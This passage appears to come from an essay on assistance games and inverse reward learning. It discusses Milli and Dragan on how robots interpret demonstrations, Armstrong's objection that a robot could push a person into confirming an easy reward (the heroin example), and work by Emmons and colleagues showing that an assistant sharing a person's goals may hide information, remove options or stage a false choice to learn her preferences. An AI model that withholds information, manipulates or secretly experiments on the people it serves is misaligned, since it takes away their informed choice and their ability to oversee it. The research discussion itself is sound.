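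Suppose the robot starts out thinking that the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees her take the pavement. If she is only trying to get somewhere, there is still a one in three chance that the grass is allowed. If she is teaching, the grass is certainly forbidden. So a robot that wrongly assumes she is teaching will rule out the grass without good reason, while one that wrongly assumes she is only trying to get somewhere will stay unsure when it should be certain.

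The more cautious mistake is never worse. Milli and Dragan prove this for any game in which the person and the robot share the same payoff, with a short argument that ranks the four combinations:

1. When the person teaches, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as one that expects ordinary behaviour, because its policy is the best response to a teacher.
2. When the robot expects ordinary behaviour, the person does at least as well by teaching as by acting for herself, because teaching means adjusting her behaviour to help that robot.
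3. When the person acts for herself, a robot that expects this does at least as well as one that expects teaching, again because its policy is the best response.

A robot that wrongly expects ordinary behaviour comes second in this ranking, and one that wrongly expects teaching comes last.

They also tested the robots on demonstrations from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Participants moved around a grid to a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away two points per step, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants scored points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and that they would receive that person's points as well as their own.

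The robot that expected teaching did worse with people who weren't teaching than the other robot did with people who were, as the theory predicted. But it did no better than the other robot even when people were trying to teach. Part of the reason may be that people didn't all teach in the same way. The standard model of ordinary behaviour was a better description of about 30 per cent of the participants asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to about 90 per cent. That drop was too small to explain its poor result with real people, so those people must also have differed from the model in ways the researchers couldn't identify.

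A model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Milli and Dragan give an example with two kinds of people and three possible demonstrations. Only the first kind gives demonstration A and only the second gives C, but both sometimes give B. A learner can tell which kind of person it is observing from A or C, even if it is badly wrong about how often people give them, so its success depends on how it interprets B. A model that is accurate about A and C but not B can therefore predict behaviour better and still be worse at working out what people want.

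This evidence favours a robot that takes people's behaviour at face value, at least until researchers understand better how people teach. The participants were teaching another person in a very simple game, so people may teach a machine differently. For example, Treiman and colleagues found that people training an AI rejected more unfair offers than usual, and a learner could mistake this for their ordinary preferences. Telling people that they are being watched lets them cooperate, but the learner still needs to account for how that knowledge changes their behaviour.

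### Armstrong's objection

Even if the robot interprets people correctly, cooperation may do more than reveal what they want. Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016) raises this objection to inverse reinforcement learning and to the assistance game, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that can influence what people do, and makes a bad assumption about how behaviour reflects values, may push them into confirming a reward function that is easy to satisfy. In the comments, Armstrong imagines someone forced at gunpoint to say that she is perfectly happy. A robot that assumed people were always rational would conclude that she enjoyed being threatened.

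Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that this shouldn't happen in the usual model, because a person's preferences are fixed before the robot acts. He said he couldn't construct a robot that followed the ordinary rules of probability and still manipulated people this way. If the robot knew it had caused the person's answer, it would give that answer less weight, and if it didn't know, it would have no reason to try to influence her.

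In another commenter's numerical example, a robot thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a person likes heroin. The drug is worth 5 to her if she does and −5 if she doesn't, and leaving her alone is worth 0. The robot expects her to report her preference correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not she has had the drug. Giving it to her has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5, or −1, so the robot leaves her alone.

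Armstrong answered that he was thinking of a robot that could predict what heroin would do to her. Suppose it knows that anyone who has had the drug will say she likes it, but still treats her answer as 80 per cent reliable. Once she says she likes it, the robot will put the probability that she does at 0.32/0.44, or about 73 per cent, and the value of having given it to her at about 2.3. It can calculate this beforehand, so it gives her the drug.

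This robot uses two incompatible models of the same person, one to predict her answer and another to interpret it. If it used the first for both, her answer would provide no evidence and the expected value would stay at −1. Christiano is right that a consistent robot avoids this mistake, but developers could easily build an inconsistent one by combining a very good predictor of behaviour, trained on a lot of data, with a simple hand-written theory of how behaviour reflects values.

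Another part of the objection also applies to consistent robots. Armstrong argues that the robot would have to do moral philosophy as people would, and do it well, although nobody can define what that means, and that it would have to keep doing so as people and the world changed. In the assistance game, however, the person knows her complete reward function from the start. A real person might know that she prefers staples but have no idea how to weigh the interests of people who may never be born.

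Christiano reported a reply that he understood to be the view of Stuart Russell, one of the researchers who proposed the assistance game. In this view, people have preferences about how to think through moral questions. A robot could learn those preferences and then do the thinking in a way that people endorse, instead of trying to learn their final answers directly. Christiano found the view very reasonable, but he had discussed it with Russell only once and warned that he might have misunderstood him.

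The reply works well for someone who knows how she wants to reach a decision but not what she will decide. A woman choosing a care home for her mother may want to visit each one, hear from her sister and take a week to think. An assistant could learn these preferences from how she has made other decisions, and help her without knowing which home she will choose. Ruth can similarly say how her therapist may influence her without knowing where the therapy will lead.

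It works less well if people have no settled view about the procedure either. Few of the Americans surveyed about communist journalists can have had a preference about question order, yet the order changed many of their answers. People who have views about how to think may disagree, and an assistant can influence those views too. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, also worried that most people don't know how to find out what they value and may be wrong if they think they do. He expected moral philosophy to be among the last activities to benefit much from AI, because people understand so little about what doing it involves.

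### When a loyal assistant hides information

The objection so far concerns robots that misunderstand people or have no complete values to learn. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) show that when neither player in an assistance game sees everything, the assistant may have reason to keep information from a person even if it has exactly her goals. An action counts as observation interference if another available action would have had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have told the person strictly more. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "interference", and it doesn't imply that the assistant has done anything objectionable.

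An assistant never needs to interfere in this way if the person knows everything it knows. In one example, an assistant tries to install some software, with an even chance of success, and can turn on a log that shows whether it worked. The person can then run an experiment, worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without the log, running the experiment would be worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. With the log, she runs it only if the installation succeeded, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns on the log, even though it will sometimes reveal that the installation failed. By contrast, earlier research showed that training from human comparisons can give a system an incentive to hide error messages.

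Interfering can help her when the assistant does know more than she does. In another example, she asks for a list of the available versions of a program, some of which won't work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones work, but it can't send her a message and can only remove versions from the list. If two of five versions work, she has a 40 per cent chance of picking a working one at random from the full list. If the assistant removes the other three, she is certain to pick one that works, even if she doesn't know that it has removed anything.

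This seems to contradict a standard result in decision theory, that extra information never makes a rational person's best choice worse. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by considering the assistant's whole policy. If the person knows that the assistant always removes exactly the versions that won't work, she can learn something from the short list that she couldn't learn from the full one. They prove that there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, even if some of its individual actions do.

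The assistant also doesn't need to shorten the list if it can tell her which versions work. Emmons and colleagues prove this for a channel that takes no time or effort and that both sides can use perfectly. They point out that in practice reading messages takes time and effort, and people and assistants sometimes misunderstand each other, so an assistant that can send text may still have some reason to hide things.

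An assistant may also hide information to find out what a person wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers for a job, and both use ordinary processors. She cares a great deal whether a computer uses ordinary processors or graphics chips, but the assistant doesn't know which she prefers, and it will later have to choose between the two kinds for her. If it makes one of the present computers look as if it uses graphics chips, her choice will reveal her preference. She may end up with a slightly worse computer this time but a much better one later.

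In principle, she could avoid this by using her choice as a code, where taking the first computer means she likes graphics chips and taking the second means she doesn't. But real people are unlikely to agree on such a code, and most would just take the computer they liked better. The assistant then does best by giving her a false choice. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant no longer needs to do this if the two can freely send each other messages.

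They avoid calling any of this deception, because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. She would know that what looks like a graphics computer might not be one. But few people know their assistant's policy that well, and a person who thought she was making a real choice would reasonably say it had deceived her. The false choice is also an experiment on her, much like closing a road to see whether she minds.

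### Hiding information from someone who makes mistakes

The assistant can have another reason to hide information when a person makes mistakes, even if neither side has private knowledge. In the example from Emmons and colleagues, a person chooses between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies only the better setting. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4.

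If she were fully rational, she would choose correctly with either the manual or the summary. Suppose instead that she chooses noisily, by the same formula as the driver with two roads, with β = 1. With the manual, she picks the better setting 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average value of about 3.86. With the summary, she picks it 98 per cent of the time in both cases, for an average of about 3.93. The summary is slightly better because it makes her less careless when little is at stake, so the assistant withholds the manual.

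The best choice depends on how careless she is. If β is 0.1, she averages about 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary, so the assistant should show her the manual. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any value of β there is some situation in which the assistant should hide information, but an assistant that misjudges β may hide it in the wrong situation. This is a serious practical difficulty because the learner can't infer β from a record of choices alone. The formula may also poorly predict how people respond to manuals. Someone who has just learned which setting is better might choose it every time, however small the difference.

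Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers, and she could see only the first. The assistant could see some of the second numbers, and could hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which meant making the choice for her. When she chose more carefully, hiding products had a downside, because it kept her from using what she knew about them. The assistant had no reason to hide products when it had no private information, and had more reason to hide them the more private information it had.

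The last result weakens the hope that openness will make a boundary unnecessary. As assistants come to know more than the people they serve, even a loyal assistant may have more reason to choose for them by controlling what they see. The simulation shows that shared goals alone don't guarantee that a person will see all her options. Emmons and colleagues haven't tested real people, so the simulation doesn't show how often this would happen with them.

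Emmons and colleagues suggest that an assistant could tell people when it is hiding something and let them override it. A button that shows all the versions of a program, or opens the full manual, would do this easily. It wouldn't help with the false choice between computers, which only works while the person believes the choice is real. The assistant would have to ask her which kind she prefers instead. Emmons and colleagues worry that asking before every decision would be a nuisance, but one general question might be enough for many of them.
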